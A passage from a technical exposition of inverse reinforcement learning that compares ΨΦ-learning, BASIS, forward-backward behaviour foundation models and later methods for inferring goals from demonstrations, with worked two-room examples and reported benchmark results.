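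The bound is therefore by far the most sensitive to reward errors. With $\gamma = 0.9$, as in the CoinGrid tests, it multiplies the reward error $\delta_r$ by 240 and the distance between tasks by only 20. With $\gamma = 0.999$, as in FruitBot, it multiplies $\delta_r$ by about two million. The motorway tests used $\gamma = 1$, which makes the bound infinite. The theorem shows which errors matter, but it can't explain the good results in these experiments.

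The distance between preference vectors can also exaggerate the difference between tasks. Suppose the only cumulant is beginning a step in B, the learner's weight is 1, and the nearest demonstrator's is 2.77. Both tasks have the same best policy. If the demonstrator follows it, the learner loses nothing by borrowing the demonstrator's policy. Yet with $\gamma = 0.5$ the bound allows a loss of 7.1, even though no policy can have a return above 2. Potential shaping has a similar effect, since ITD may infer different preferences for a demonstrator and a learner with the same goal.

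The theorem assumes that each demonstrator is optimal for its own reward, whereas ITD assumes soft-optimal agents. But GPI's basic guarantee still holds, up to estimation errors, even if the borrowed policies aren't optimal. The theorem also assumes that the learner and demonstrators face the same transitions, so it wouldn't cover a lorry that learns from sports cars. The bound from Nikulski and colleagues allows transitions to differ.

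### Tests on the road and in games

Filos and colleagues tested ΨΦ-learning on a simulated motorway with three kinds of traffic. When the other cars had the same goal as the learner, behavioural cloning and SQIL learned fastest. ΨΦ-learning was competitive with them and did better than both a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which learns only from its own rewards, and a DQN with an added cloning loss.

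In the adversarial version, the other cars stood still while the learner had to accelerate and reach a particular lane. Cloning and SQIL performed poorly because they copied the stationary cars. The DQN agents did best, and ΨΦ-learning performed about as well. This supports the claim that bad demonstrations do little harm, although standing still is easy to reject because it earns so little under the learner's reward.

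ΨΦ-learning clearly outperformed every other method in the mixed-goal version, where the drivers preferred different speeds, lanes and following distances. It also did best in FruitBot, where the learner watched three agents while it played. One collected fruit and other objects, one avoided fruit and collected the other objects, and one acted at random. The method was designed for cases like these, where the demonstrators are partly useful. But each learning curve averages only three runs, so large differences between methods are more trustworthy than small ones.

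The learner's rewards also helped it predict what others would do. In Roundabout, where the learner had to take an exit that none of the other cars took, ΨΦ-learning predicted about 95% of the held-back actions, compared with a little over 80% for cloning and for ITD alone, which both learned only from unlabelled demonstrations. Filos and colleagues attribute the gain to better cumulants. But the learner's practice also trains the first layers that the networks share, so some of the gain may come from training on more traffic.

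The CoinGrid experiment tested how quickly the learner adapts to a new goal. The learner first saw demonstrators collect red or green coins, then faced four tasks that rewarded or penalised each colour. The table shows the scores, out of a maximum of 1.0.

| New task | ΨΦ-learning, no practice | ΨΦ-learning, 1 episode | SQIL, 0 or 1 episode | SQIL, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect red and green | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
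| Collect red, avoid green | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Collect green, avoid red | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoid both | −0.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Without practice, the learner has no rewards from which to infer its new preferences, and it does badly at tasks that involve avoiding a colour. One episode of practice fixes this because the learner only has to fit four weights, one for each cumulant. SQIL has no separate representation of the goal, so it has to relearn its behaviour. The learner's quick adaptation depends on the cumulants already matching the coins' colours. A new task that penalised, say, turning left would require new cumulants as well as new weights.

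### BASIS: practise first, then infer

People can infer each other's goals from little evidence. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example that someone walking towards a wall is more likely to want the light switch than to be heading for an arbitrary point. They suggest that people can guess this because they have pursued many goals themselves, and BASIS gives a learner similar experience. In the first stage, the learner practises $K$ tasks with different known rewards in the same environment. In the second, it sees demonstrations of a new task and infers the demonstrator's preferences $w_e$.

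| Stage | Loss | What it compares | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Reward | $\Phi^\top w_k$ and the observed reward | $\Phi$, $w_k$ |
| Practice | Soft Q-learning | $\Psi^\top w_k$ and the reward plus the discounted next value | $\Psi$, $w_k$ |
| Practice | Successor features | $\Psi$ and $\Phi + \gamma\Psi'$ | $\Psi$ |
| Inference | Behavioural cloning | Predicted and demonstrated actions | $\Psi$, $w_e$ |
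| Inference | Successor features | $\Psi$ and $\Phi + \gamma\Psi'$ | $\Psi$ |

Here $\Psi'$ stands for the successor features of the next state and action. Abdulhai and colleagues call the successor-feature loss an ITD loss, but it is the ordinary temporal difference loss, which leaves the cumulants fixed. This is enough here because BASIS has already learned its cumulants from rewards. Adjusting $\Phi$ during inference as well made hardly any difference to performance on the motorway.

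BASIS also uses a single network $\Psi$ for all tasks, whereas ITD trains one for each demonstrator. During practice, the network receives a label for the current task. During inference, that label is blank, and $w_e$ starts at the average of the practice tasks' preferences. The learner then adapts both $\Psi$ and $w_e$, because the demonstrator may follow a policy that suits none of the practice tasks.

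The two losses that train $\Psi$ during practice aren't quite compatible. Soft Q-learning includes entropy bonuses in the value, while the successor-feature loss leaves them out. For an agent that heads for B with probability 0.8 in the two-room world, the first loss would make every action value 0.5 higher than the second. A constant gap like this wouldn't affect behaviour, but in general training has to trade one loss off against the other.

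### How well BASIS infers goals

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in a grid world with fruit of three colours and in the same two driving simulators, with 10 random seeds for each result. In the grid world, the learner practised three tasks, each rewarding one colour. The demonstrator then collected red fruit 80% of the time, orange 20%, and never green. In the motorway test, the learner practised ten tasks with different combinations of speed, lane and following distance before it saw a new combination.

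They compared BASIS with IQ-Learn, another method called inverse Q-learning, and a version of BASIS pretrained on demonstrations of other tasks instead of rewards. They measured the value difference, which is the expert's return minus the learner's, both under the true reward. In all three environments, BASIS beat the other methods' best final result with less than a third of the demonstrations.

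That count leaves out the rewarded practice, which IQ-Learn and inverse Q-learning didn't have. Practice in a simulator is usually easier to get than human demonstrations, so needing fewer demonstrations is useful, but the comparison doesn't show that BASIS makes better use of each demonstration. BASIS also fell short of perfect performance, with a value difference of 15 even after 10,000 demonstrations of fruit picking, a task where the expert earned 40.

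The comparison with pretraining on demonstrations is the most direct evidence of what rewards add, because that version used the same network as BASIS and trained with the cloning and ITD losses throughout. It did worse than BASIS everywhere, partly because it hadn't learned the fruit tasks as well after the same amount of pretraining. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't test ΨΦ-learning itself.

BASIS also reproduced the demonstrator's habits better than the other methods. On the motorway, where the demonstrator preferred the left lane, BASIS matched this preference 80% of the time and IQ-Learn 60%. The other two methods used the lanes almost equally.

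Removing either rewarded practice or successor features made the results worse in all three environments. Without practice, the method still matched or beat the three competing methods on fruit picking and the motorway, so successor features and the inference losses account for some of its success there. It did poorly at the roundabout without practice, while a version with practice but no successor features beat two of the competing methods there. This suggests that practice matters more in complex traffic.

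### Why BASIS can predict the reward itself

Abdulhai and colleagues also measured the mean squared error between the inferred reward and the true one, which is a harder test than measuring the quality of the resulting behaviour. BASIS had the lowest error in all three environments. In fruit picking, its error after 100 demonstrations was below that of the other methods after 1,000. On the motorway, it was already lower after a single demonstration.

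Demonstrations alone couldn't have produced this accuracy. The first demonstrator in the two-room world has an actual reward of 2.77 for each step that begins in B. The reward that ITD recovers explains the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, but its mean squared error over the four combinations of room and action is 6.6, compared with 3.8 for predicting zero everywhere. More demonstrations would not reduce the error, because the recovered and actual rewards differ by potential shaping.

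Suppose instead that the learner first practises two tasks, one that gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in A and another that does the same for B. It then uses these two rewards as its fixed cumulants, so it can't express a reward for ending in B. To explain the demonstrator, it needs a weight on B that is 2.77 higher than its weight on A. Adding the same number to both weights still doesn't change behaviour, but the fixed cumulants rule out every other kind of shaping.

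The remaining constant depends on where the learner starts. If $w_e$ begins at the average of the two tasks, $(0.5, 0.5)$, and $\Psi$ is already correct for this demonstrator, gradient steps on the cloning loss lower the first weight and raise the second by the same amount, ending at $(-0.89, 1.89)$. The mean squared error is 0.79, about an eighth of the error under ITD. The form of the reward and the starting point came from practice, and the demonstrations supplied only the difference between the weights.

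The size of the rewards has to come from practice too, because behaviour doesn't reveal the demonstrator's temperature. BASIS starts with weights that predict rewards of a realistic size, which probably explains part of its low error after one motorway demonstration. Measuring the error before that demonstration would show how much the demonstration contributed.

This accuracy therefore depends on the practice tasks resembling the demonstrator's, as they did in the experiments. A preference for red over orange fruit is a mixture of tasks that the learner had practised, and the motorway goals all combined the same few elements. If the first demonstrator were instead rewarded for ending its steps in B, a learner with the practice described above would predict its actions perfectly but still wrongly infer a reward for beginning steps there.

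Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design a relevant set of practice tasks. This may be manageable for a driving simulator, where most people could list the main things drivers care about. It is harder when IRL is meant to find out what matters to someone, because the designer has to anticipate the answer when choosing the tasks.

### Later alternatives to rewarded practice

Features can also be learned from many people's judgements, which avoids having to design tasks. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does this for models that predict which responses people prefer. It learns features from many users' ratings, then infers a new user's weights from a few dozen pairs of examples that the user has ranked. These are the same two stages as in BASIS, and the features can represent users whose preferences nobody in the training data shared.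 But the method needs answers from the new user, and a driver observed in traffic doesn't provide any.

Another option is to replace rewards with the assumption that each agent's action scores are a weighted sum of shared functions. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where, as in ITD, they learn from the behaviour of many agents. They solve for a reward only once per shared function, which with 128 agents was up to 13 times as fast as solving for each agent separately. An agent doesn't need to have visited every state as long as enough others have.

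Tran and colleagues pick out one reward by assuming that a chosen average of the rewards in each state has a known value. For example, if the two actions' rewards are assumed to average zero in each room, the first demonstrator's reward must be 0.69 for ending in B and −0.69 for ending in A. The actual reward, 2.77 for either action in B, violates this assumption, and the demonstrator's behaviour would not reveal the mistake. BASIS can go wrong in a similar way if its practice tasks are unsuitable, but the designer has at least specified rewards that someone can inspect.

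*MA-UITD*, which extends ITD to interacting agents, also relies on an assumption, namely that rewards depend on the state in which a step ends. This would settle the question about room B by convention. The method is designed to find a reward compatible with the behaviour instead of the unique true one. It found different rewards for leaders and followers in recordings of animals foraging together, but there is no true reward to check these against.

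Practice can also help without rewards. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) give a robot a few demonstrations of a new task, many demonstrations of related tasks, and time to practise the new one. A classifier trained on all the demonstrations rewards actions that look right for the task. A second function, trained during practice, estimates how many steps the robot is from a state the expert visited, and the robot gets an extra reward for reducing this distance.

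That extra reward is nearly potential-based shaping when the discount factor is close to 1, so it should guide the robot back after a mistake without greatly changing which behaviour is best. The method succeeded in 81.2% of trials on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best competitor on each task. It produces a useful training signal for the new task, but doesn't separate a demonstrator's preferences from features that all the tasks share.

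A learner can also use its own reward as a guess at everyone else's. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed and Jose, 2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what happens to others, whereas ΨΦ-learning would infer each other agent's preferences separately. With this simpler approach, agents learned to cooperate in all three test environments, and they often divided the proceeds more fairly than when they could see each other's true rewards. The approach would mislead an agent whose neighbours want something different, as when an impatient driver assumes that everyone else is in a hurry.

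Borrowing becomes riskier when several learners do it at once. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zhao and Li (2026) prove that a team whose members each apply GPI separately can do worse than every policy in its library, even if each member's reward depends only on its own actions. Each member's successor features describe what happened when its teammates followed their old policies, so the predictions become wrong when the teammates switch. For example, two cars approaching a narrow bridge may each have learned that going first works well because the other car used to wait. If both now go first, they meet in the middle of the bridge.

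Zhao and Li show that the guarantee holds again if the whole team switches together to one jointly trained policy, but this doesn't work when members have different goals. They therefore train an extra network to choose a policy for each member based on what the others are doing. In a simulation of nearly 200 traffic signals, this method performed as well as policies retrained for each goal. In Filos and colleagues' motorway tests, the cars around the learner followed fixed scripts, so the tests don't show what would happen if every car were borrowing from the others.

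## Can a model pretrained without rewards infer a goal from a demonstration?

BASIS can infer a goal from few demonstrations, but only after someone has designed suitable practice tasks. A behaviour foundation model does not need practice tasks. Its developers train it once, on reward-free exploratory transitions from one environment, and it then provides policies for many tasks without further reinforcement learning. A user with a demonstration only has to find the policy that fits it.

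### Counting visits to regions

The successor representation counts visits to single states, which doesn't work when states are continuous, like the joint angles of a robot. The successor measure instead gives the expected discounted number of future visits to a region $X$:

$$M^\pi(s,a,X) = \sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1}\in X \mid s,a,\pi).$$

The count starts with the state that the first action leads to. If the reward depends on the state in which a step ends, the value of an action is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward at the state visited:

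$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \int M^\pi(s,a,ds')\, r(s').$$

### The forward-backward factorisation

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, approximate the successor measure by a product of two learned functions. The forward function $F$ and the backward function $B$ each return a vector of $d$ numbers, and

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds'),$$

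where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. $F$ describes where the agent is heading, and $B$ describes how a state can be reached. Their product is large when $s'$ is easy to reach from $s$. As in a universal successor features approximator, a task vector $z$ selects the policy:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

For a known reward $r$, one average gives the right $z$. Putting the factorisation into the formula for $Q$ gives

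$$Q^{\pi_z}(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big].$$

If the agent sets $z = z_r$, then in every state $\pi_z$ takes the action with the highest value under $\pi_z$ itself. No change of action can improve such a policy, so it is optimal for $r$. Touati and Ollivier's original version counts visits to state-action pairs, but the version here, like many later models, counts only visits to states.

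Suppose half the data comes from each room in the two-room world. Two dimensions are enough to represent the rooms, using the backward vectors $(1,-1)$ for room A and $(1,1)$ for room B. The first component of $z_r$ is the average reward of the two rooms, and the second, $z_2$, is room B's reward minus room A's, divided by two. Only $z_2$ affects the policy, which goes to room B if $z_2$ is positive and to room A if it is negative.

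| Room the action leads to | F if z₂ > 0 | F if z₂ < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| B | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| A | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |

A reward of 1 for ending a step in B gives $z_r = (0.5, 0.5)$. This yields the correct values of $2\times0.5 + 2\times0.5 = 2$ for going to B and 1 for going to A.

$F$ is also a set of successor features. Its cumulants are $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]^{-1}B(s)$, where the expectation is over the training data, and $z$ is the preference vector. Unlike in the methods of Barreto and Borsa, nobody has to supply the cumulants.

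### Training on exploratory transitions

The successor measure satisfies a Bellman equation, so temporal difference learning can train both functions. Take a recorded transition $(s,a,s')$, a random $z$ and an unrelated state $s^+$ from the data, and let $m_z(s,a,s^+)$ stand for the product of $F(s,a,z)$ and $B(s^+)$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m_z(s,a,s^+) - \gamma\, \bar m_z(s',a',s^+)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_z(s,a,s')\big],$$

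where $a'$ is the action $\pi_z$ would take in $s'$ and the bar marks a stop-gradient. The first term makes the predicted visits to $s^+$ consistent before and after the transition. The second raises the prediction for the state that the transition actually reached.

The transitions carry no rewards, but each random $z$ represents a made-up reward function, so the model in effect trains on many random tasks. An extra penalty keeps the components of $B$ uncorrelated and equal in scale. Rotating $F$ and $B$ together still leaves their product unchanged, so a single component of $z$ may not mean anything by itself.

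Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman. With large enough $d$, its agents reached arbitrary goals about as reliably as agents trained specifically for that. After training, adding the backward vectors of two targets sent the agent to the nearer one, and subtracting the vectors of forbidden places made it avoid them.

The method doesn't solve the problem of exploration. If the data contained no moves out of room B, the network would have to extrapolate to predict what happens after one, and no choice of $z$ would correct a wrong prediction.

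### From a demonstration to a task vector

*Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) adapts several older imitation methods to infer $z$ from demonstrations, while $F$, $B$ and the policies stay frozen.

Their simplest method, ER-FB, makes up a reward from the demonstrated states. It uses $r = \rho_e/\rho$, where $\rho_e$ is the distribution of states in the demonstrations, so a state earns more if the expert visits it more often than the exploratory data do. In the formula for $z_r$, the two $\rho$ terms cancel and leave

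$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_e}\big[B(s)\big],$$

the average backward vector of the demonstrated states. The first demonstrator in the two-room world ends 80% of its steps in B, so $z = (1, 0.6)$. A variant called RER-FB uses the reward $\rho_e/(\rho+\rho_e)$, which can't exceed 1, and gives $(0.45, 0.16)$. Both vectors select the policy that always heads for B.

If the demonstrations include actions, BC-FB looks for the $z$ that makes them most likely, by minimising

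$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_z(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

This is the behavioural cloning loss, but the learner fits the $d$ numbers in $z$ instead of a whole network. It also searches only policies that are approximately optimal for some reward, which rules out much of the erratic behaviour that ordinary cloning can produce from little data.

FM-FB matches successor features. From each demonstrated state, the features that $\pi_z$ is predicted to meet should equal those the expert went on to meet:

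$$\min_z\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \mathbb{E}[BB^\top]\,F(s_t,z) - \sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k B(s_{t+k+1}) \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $F(s_t,z)$ is the average of $F(s_t,a,z)$ over the actions of $\pi_z$. Abbeel and Ng matched totals averaged over starting states, which can hide differences. An agent that always stays and one that always moves visit the two rooms equally often if half their runs start in each room. Comparing them from each room separately tells them apart.

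BBell-FB makes a similar comparison for each transition. The predicted features at $s_t$ should equal the features of $s_{t+1}$ plus the discounted prediction from $s_{t+1}$. ITD also reduces this kind of error, but it adjusts the cumulants and successor features, whereas BBell-FB adjusts only $z$.

At each step, Goal-FB sets $z = B(s_{t+k})$, where $s_{t+k}$ is a state slightly ahead in the demonstration. Because it follows the expert this way instead of inferring one lasting goal, it can copy an expert whose goals change. However, it can do so only along a single recorded trajectory, and it has no target after the recording ends.

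### Results with one demonstration

Pirotta and colleagues tested these methods on 21 tasks involving a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. They pretrained the methods on exploratory data only, then gave each one a single demonstration from an expert agent trained on the true reward. The competing methods, except Goal-TD3, trained a new policy for each task from the same exploratory data and demonstration. Goal-TD3 is a pretrained goal-reaching policy. The scores are percentages of the expert's return.

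| Method | How it uses the demonstration | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-FB | Moving goal | 76.6 | not given |
| Goal-TD3 | Moving goal | 72.3 | not given |
| TD3-IL | Reward for expert states, new policy | 70.0 | 7 h 3 min |
| ER-FB | Reward for expert states | 68.8 | under 5 s |
| RER-FB | Capped reward for expert states | 68.5 | not given |
| BC-FB | Likelihood of actions | 68.2 | 1 min |
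| BBell-FB | One-step consistency | 59.1 | 4 min |
| FM-FB | Successor feature matching | 50.9 | not given |
| Behavioural cloning | Likelihood of actions, new policy | 30.9 | 3 h 14 min |
| IQ-Learn | Inferred values, new policy | 11.2 | not given |

BC-FB's lead over ordinary cloning is the clearest evidence that pretraining helps. Both methods use the same loss and demonstration, yet on the walker BC-FB scored 67.4 and cloning 5.6. The comparison with TD3-IL shows a gain in speed but not in quality. The times also exclude pretraining, which is worthwhile only if the user has many tasks in the same environment.

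IQ-Learn's low score is consistent with its success on the simulated humanoid, where it could collect new data by acting in the simulation. Here it had only fixed data, almost none of which came from an expert. Pirotta and colleagues found that similar methods did much better when the fixed data included expert behaviour.

In another test, the expert held a series of yoga poses for 100 steps each, so no single $z$ could describe the whole demonstration. Goal-FB scored 49.5, about the same as Goal-TD3's 50.8, while a transformer trained to continue trajectories scored 17.6.

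As with ITD, high returns don't show that the inferred reward resembles the expert's. ER-FB in particular rewards whatever states the expert visited, including those visited out of habits unrelated to the goal, so its $z$ is a useful summary of the behaviour but weak evidence of what the expert wanted.

### What a task vector can express

Each $z$ selects a policy and also stands for a reward, which is a weighted sum of the components of $B$:

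$$r_z(s) = B(s)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[BB^\top]^{-1} z.$$

In the two-room world, this is $z_1 + z_2$ for ending in B and $z_1 - z_2$ for ending in A. ER-FB and RER-FB gave different results but led to the same behaviour, because many vectors select the same policy. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that task vectors are ambiguous in general for this reason.

When a demonstrator's goal can't be expressed as a weighted sum, ER-FB infers a different goal that can. The third demonstrator moves with probability 0.8 from either room, so it ends half its steps in each. ER-FB therefore infers $z = (1, 0)$, a constant reward under which every policy is optimal. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because this $B$ depends only on the room where a step ends and so can't represent a reward for moving. For cases where the order of states matters, Pirotta and colleagues suggest training $B$ on pairs of successive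 states, which would let the model distinguish moving from staying.

In more complicated environments, the number of dimensions, $d$, limits the model. In Touati and Ollivier's small maze, an agent with $d = 25$ often stopped right next to its goal because the model blurred the reward over neighbouring squares. With $d = 75$, the blurring was much weaker. Touati and Ollivier expect a low-dimensional model to capture broad, long-distance patterns before local details.

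*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact factorisation over states and actions needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With continuous states, no finite number of dimensions $d$ is enough. The paper also proves that with fewer dimensions, the error in predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, if $\mathbb{E}[B(s)r(s)]$ is zero, the model predicts a value of zero for every action, however large the reward is.

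Despite this worst case, results can still be good in practice, because the rewards people care about are often smooth. About 100 dimensions were enough for navigation in Ms. Pacman, which has an enormous number of possible screens. But the model is most likely to infer the wrong goal when the demonstrator's goal is unusual or very precise, and it gives no warning when this happens.

*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) attributes the blurring to the linear dependence of $z$ on the reward, and proposes features that remove this restriction. It also reports that the original method had worked mainly on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion, using data from undirected exploration.

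### Demonstrators who vary their choices

The policy $\pi_z$ normally takes the best action every time, so in the two-room world it can always head for A or always for B, but it can't head for B with probability 0.8. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) adds an entropy bonus during pretraining, which makes the policies soft-optimal.

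The length of $z$ then controls how consistently the agent acts, as the length of the preference vector does in ITD. For the first demonstrator, the two actions differ by 2 in the second component of $F$, so odds of 4 to 1 require $2z_2 = \log 4$, or $z_2 = 0.69$. With $z_1 = 0$, the corresponding reward is 0.69 for ending in B and −0.69 for ending in A. The model reproduces the demonstrator's choices exactly, but this $B$ can't represent the demonstrator's actual reward, which is 2.77 for each step that begins in B.

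Bagatella and colleagues prove that an exact model over states and actions contains a nearly optimal policy for any differentiable function of the agent's visits, including one that measures how closely those visits match a demonstrator's. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable vector $z$ exists. To find one, their method tries candidate vectors and estimates the visits each would produce, without further training.

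### Making pretraining more reliable

$F$ predicts what $\pi_z$ will do, but $\pi_z$ is defined by $F$, so a change in one changes the other. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence fails for this reason. In a test with three states and three actions, the original method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts the future under the fixed policy that collected the data. In the same test, its errors, measured against its own, simpler target, fell below one millionth.

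One-step FB then picks the action with the highest $F^\top z$, as if the data-collecting agent would choose every action after that. This can fail when a task needs several good choices in a row, as it did for the agent stuck in room B with a library of one policy. On the benchmarks, stability mostly mattered more than this weakness. The table shows average returns on three simulated robots, along with those of TD-JEPA, which trains its features and predictor together.

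| Robot | Original FB | One-step FB | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 316 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 185 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 461 |

Across all ten sets of tasks, one-step FB averaged 1.4 times the original method's return and beat TD-JEPA on nine of them. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results. These tests used rewards to work out $z$, so they measure the quality of the pretrained model, not how well it infers goals from demonstrations.

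The choice of random tasks during pretraining also matters. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that most random vectors make poor training tasks. If a robot's possible behaviours differ along only 5 of 50 dimensions, on average only a tenth of a random vector's squared length lies in those 5. The rest doesn't help distinguish good behaviour from bad, just as $z_1$ doesn't in the two-room world.

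They instead take stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features along each, and scale the result to length 1. This improved returns on new tasks by 20% on average, across several methods and environments. Their formula is close to the one ER-FB uses to infer $z$, so the model trains on vectors similar to those it will receive from demonstrations. The gain depends on later tasks resembling something in the data, which is likely for walking and jumping but less so for a skill the exploring agent never performed.

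### Humanoids and transfer between bodies

A humanoid that explores at random usually falls over. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) therefore added motion-capture recordings of people, which contain no actions or rewards, to the training of Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated humanoid. A discriminator keeps the learned policies close to human movement. The model can follow a motion, reach a pose or maximise a given reward, and it performed competitively with methods trained for each task. A later model, BFM-Zero, applied the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1.

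To follow a demonstrated motion, these models add up the backward vectors of the next few frames and rescale the sum to get $z$, which they update as the motion continues. Like Goal-FB, this method tracks what the demonstrator is doing from moment to moment and doesn't produce one lasting preference vector.

A task vector also has no meaning outside the model that produced it. Training the same method on a second robot takes over 100 hours of GPU time and produces unrelated coordinates. *CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by keeping the G1's backward function and mapping other robots' motions into its coordinates. It converts each human motion to every robot's body, so that matching frames show the same moment of the movement. It then trains an encoder to map each robot's frame to the vector that the G1's model gives for the matching frame.

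The encoder takes less than an hour to train, and policies that follow its vectors take about ten more hours. On three humanoids, the average joint error of these policies when tracking motions was 0.025 radians (1.4 degrees) larger than that of policies that received the joint angles directly. The method could also process all 41 reward prompts. On a robot left out of the encoder's training, tracking reached up to 89% of the performance on robots included in it.

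The new robots learn to track motions rather than to maximise $F^\top z$, so the proof that $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal doesn't apply to them. A vector inferred from one body can specify a movement for another, but copying a short robot's movement may not be the best way for a tall robot to earn a reward.

### When the dynamics change after pretraining

$F$ describes the physics in the exploratory data. If a robot's joints wear out or it picks up a heavy load, $F$'s predictions become wrong, as they did when the door between the two rooms began to stick. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) adds an encoder that infers the current physics from recent experience, but the method requires pretraining on data from several versions of the environment.

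Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, need data from only one version. They leave the pretrained model alone and choose $z$ more cautiously:

$$\min_z \max_{T} \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_T}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_z(s), \pi_D(s))\big],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two policies' actions differ, and $\rho_T$ is the distribution of states the demonstrator would visit under transition probabilities $T$. An imagined opponent chooses $T$, within limits, to make the imitation look as bad as possible.

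The faster version, RBFM-Light, lets the opponent shift a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight between demonstrated states. With the paper's value of $\varepsilon = 0.8$, 80% of the weight goes to the state where the imitation is worst and the rest to the worst fifth of states. This keeps the learner from neglecting a rare situation that might become common under new physics. RBFM-Heavy is less pessimistic because it allows only shifts that the demonstrator could produce under some transition probabilities.

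Agrawal and colleagues tested RBFM-Heavy and RBFM-Light on the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot, with changes such as doubled body mass, stiff joints and softer ground. As the changes grew, RBFM-Heavy generally kept the highest returns, followed by RBFM-Light, while returns fell fastest with ordinary inference of $z$. Finding $z$ took 10 minutes with RBFM-Heavy, 5 minutes with RBFM-Light and 1 minute with ordinary inference, compared with over five hours for methods that train a robust policy for each task.

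The demonstrations came from a pretrained behaviour foundation model, not an independently trained expert, so a suitable $z$ was likely to exist. A human demonstrator wouldn't guarantee that. The theory also fits the tests poorly, because it limits how far the probabilities of the next state can change. In a deterministic simulator, even slightly stronger gravity replaces one certain outcome with another, which is the largest change this measure allows.

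Both versions also assume that the demonstrator would act the same way in each state under the new physics, which ignores the Lucas critique. A driver, for example, brakes earlier on an icy road. Robust inference makes the copied behaviour less fragile, but it doesn't predict how someone with the demonstrator's goal would adapt.

The amount of exploratory data also mattered. When Agrawal and colleagues pretrained on 100,000 transitions, results on the walker's flipping task were erratic and no method was clearly better. Robust inference had a consistent advantage only with a million transitions.

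## How much of a reward does one demonstrator's behaviour reveal?

Many of the failures so far came from too little data, or from data that missed the states that mattered. Suppose instead that an observer has watched one demonstrator long enough to know exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature. If it still can't work something out about the reward, neither can any method that learns from this demonstrator's behaviour alone, including ITD and the behaviour foundation models.

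### A perfectly optimal demonstrator

A demonstrator that always takes the best action reveals very little. Suppose one in the two-room world always heads for B, by moving when it is in A and staying when it is in B. Once there it collects the reward for staying in B forever, which is worth $2r(B,\text{stay})$ when $\gamma = 0.5$. From A, its behaviour is worth $r(A,\text{move}) + r(B,\text{stay})$. This behaviour is optimal as long as neither of the other two actions would be better:

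$$r(A,\text{stay}) \le \tfrac12\big[r(A,\text{move}) + r(B,\text{stay})\big], \qquad r(B,\text{move}) \le \tfrac32\, r(B,\text{stay}) - \tfrac12\, r(A,\text{move}).$$

The observer gets only two inequalities about four unknown rewards. The two actions that the demonstrator takes can have any rewards. The rewards of the other two actions have an upper limit but no lower limit.

The demonstrator's choices don't even reveal which action has the larger immediate reward. If the reward is 0 for moving out of A and 1 for staying in B, the upper limit on the reward for moving out of B is 1.5. That reward could therefore be 1.4, and the demonstrator would still stay in B, because leaving would lose it more than the extra 0.4 on later steps.

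The second inequality also qualifies an example from Cao and colleagues, which assigns any positive rewards to the observed actions and zero to all others. If the reward for moving out of A is more than three times the reward for staying in B, the best policy is to keep moving back and forth between A and B.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes all the rewards that share the same optimal actions. These are exactly the rewards produced by choosing any value for each state, then setting the reward of every optimal action so that taking it is worth the value of its state, and the reward of every other action low enough that taking it is worth less. The observer also needs to know which actions tie for optimal. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator always takes the first out of habit, the observer can't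 tell that the second was just as good.

### One reward for every value function

A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more, and Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much more. They use the version of soft-optimality that includes entropy bonuses. If $f$ is the reward, the action values, state values and policy satisfy

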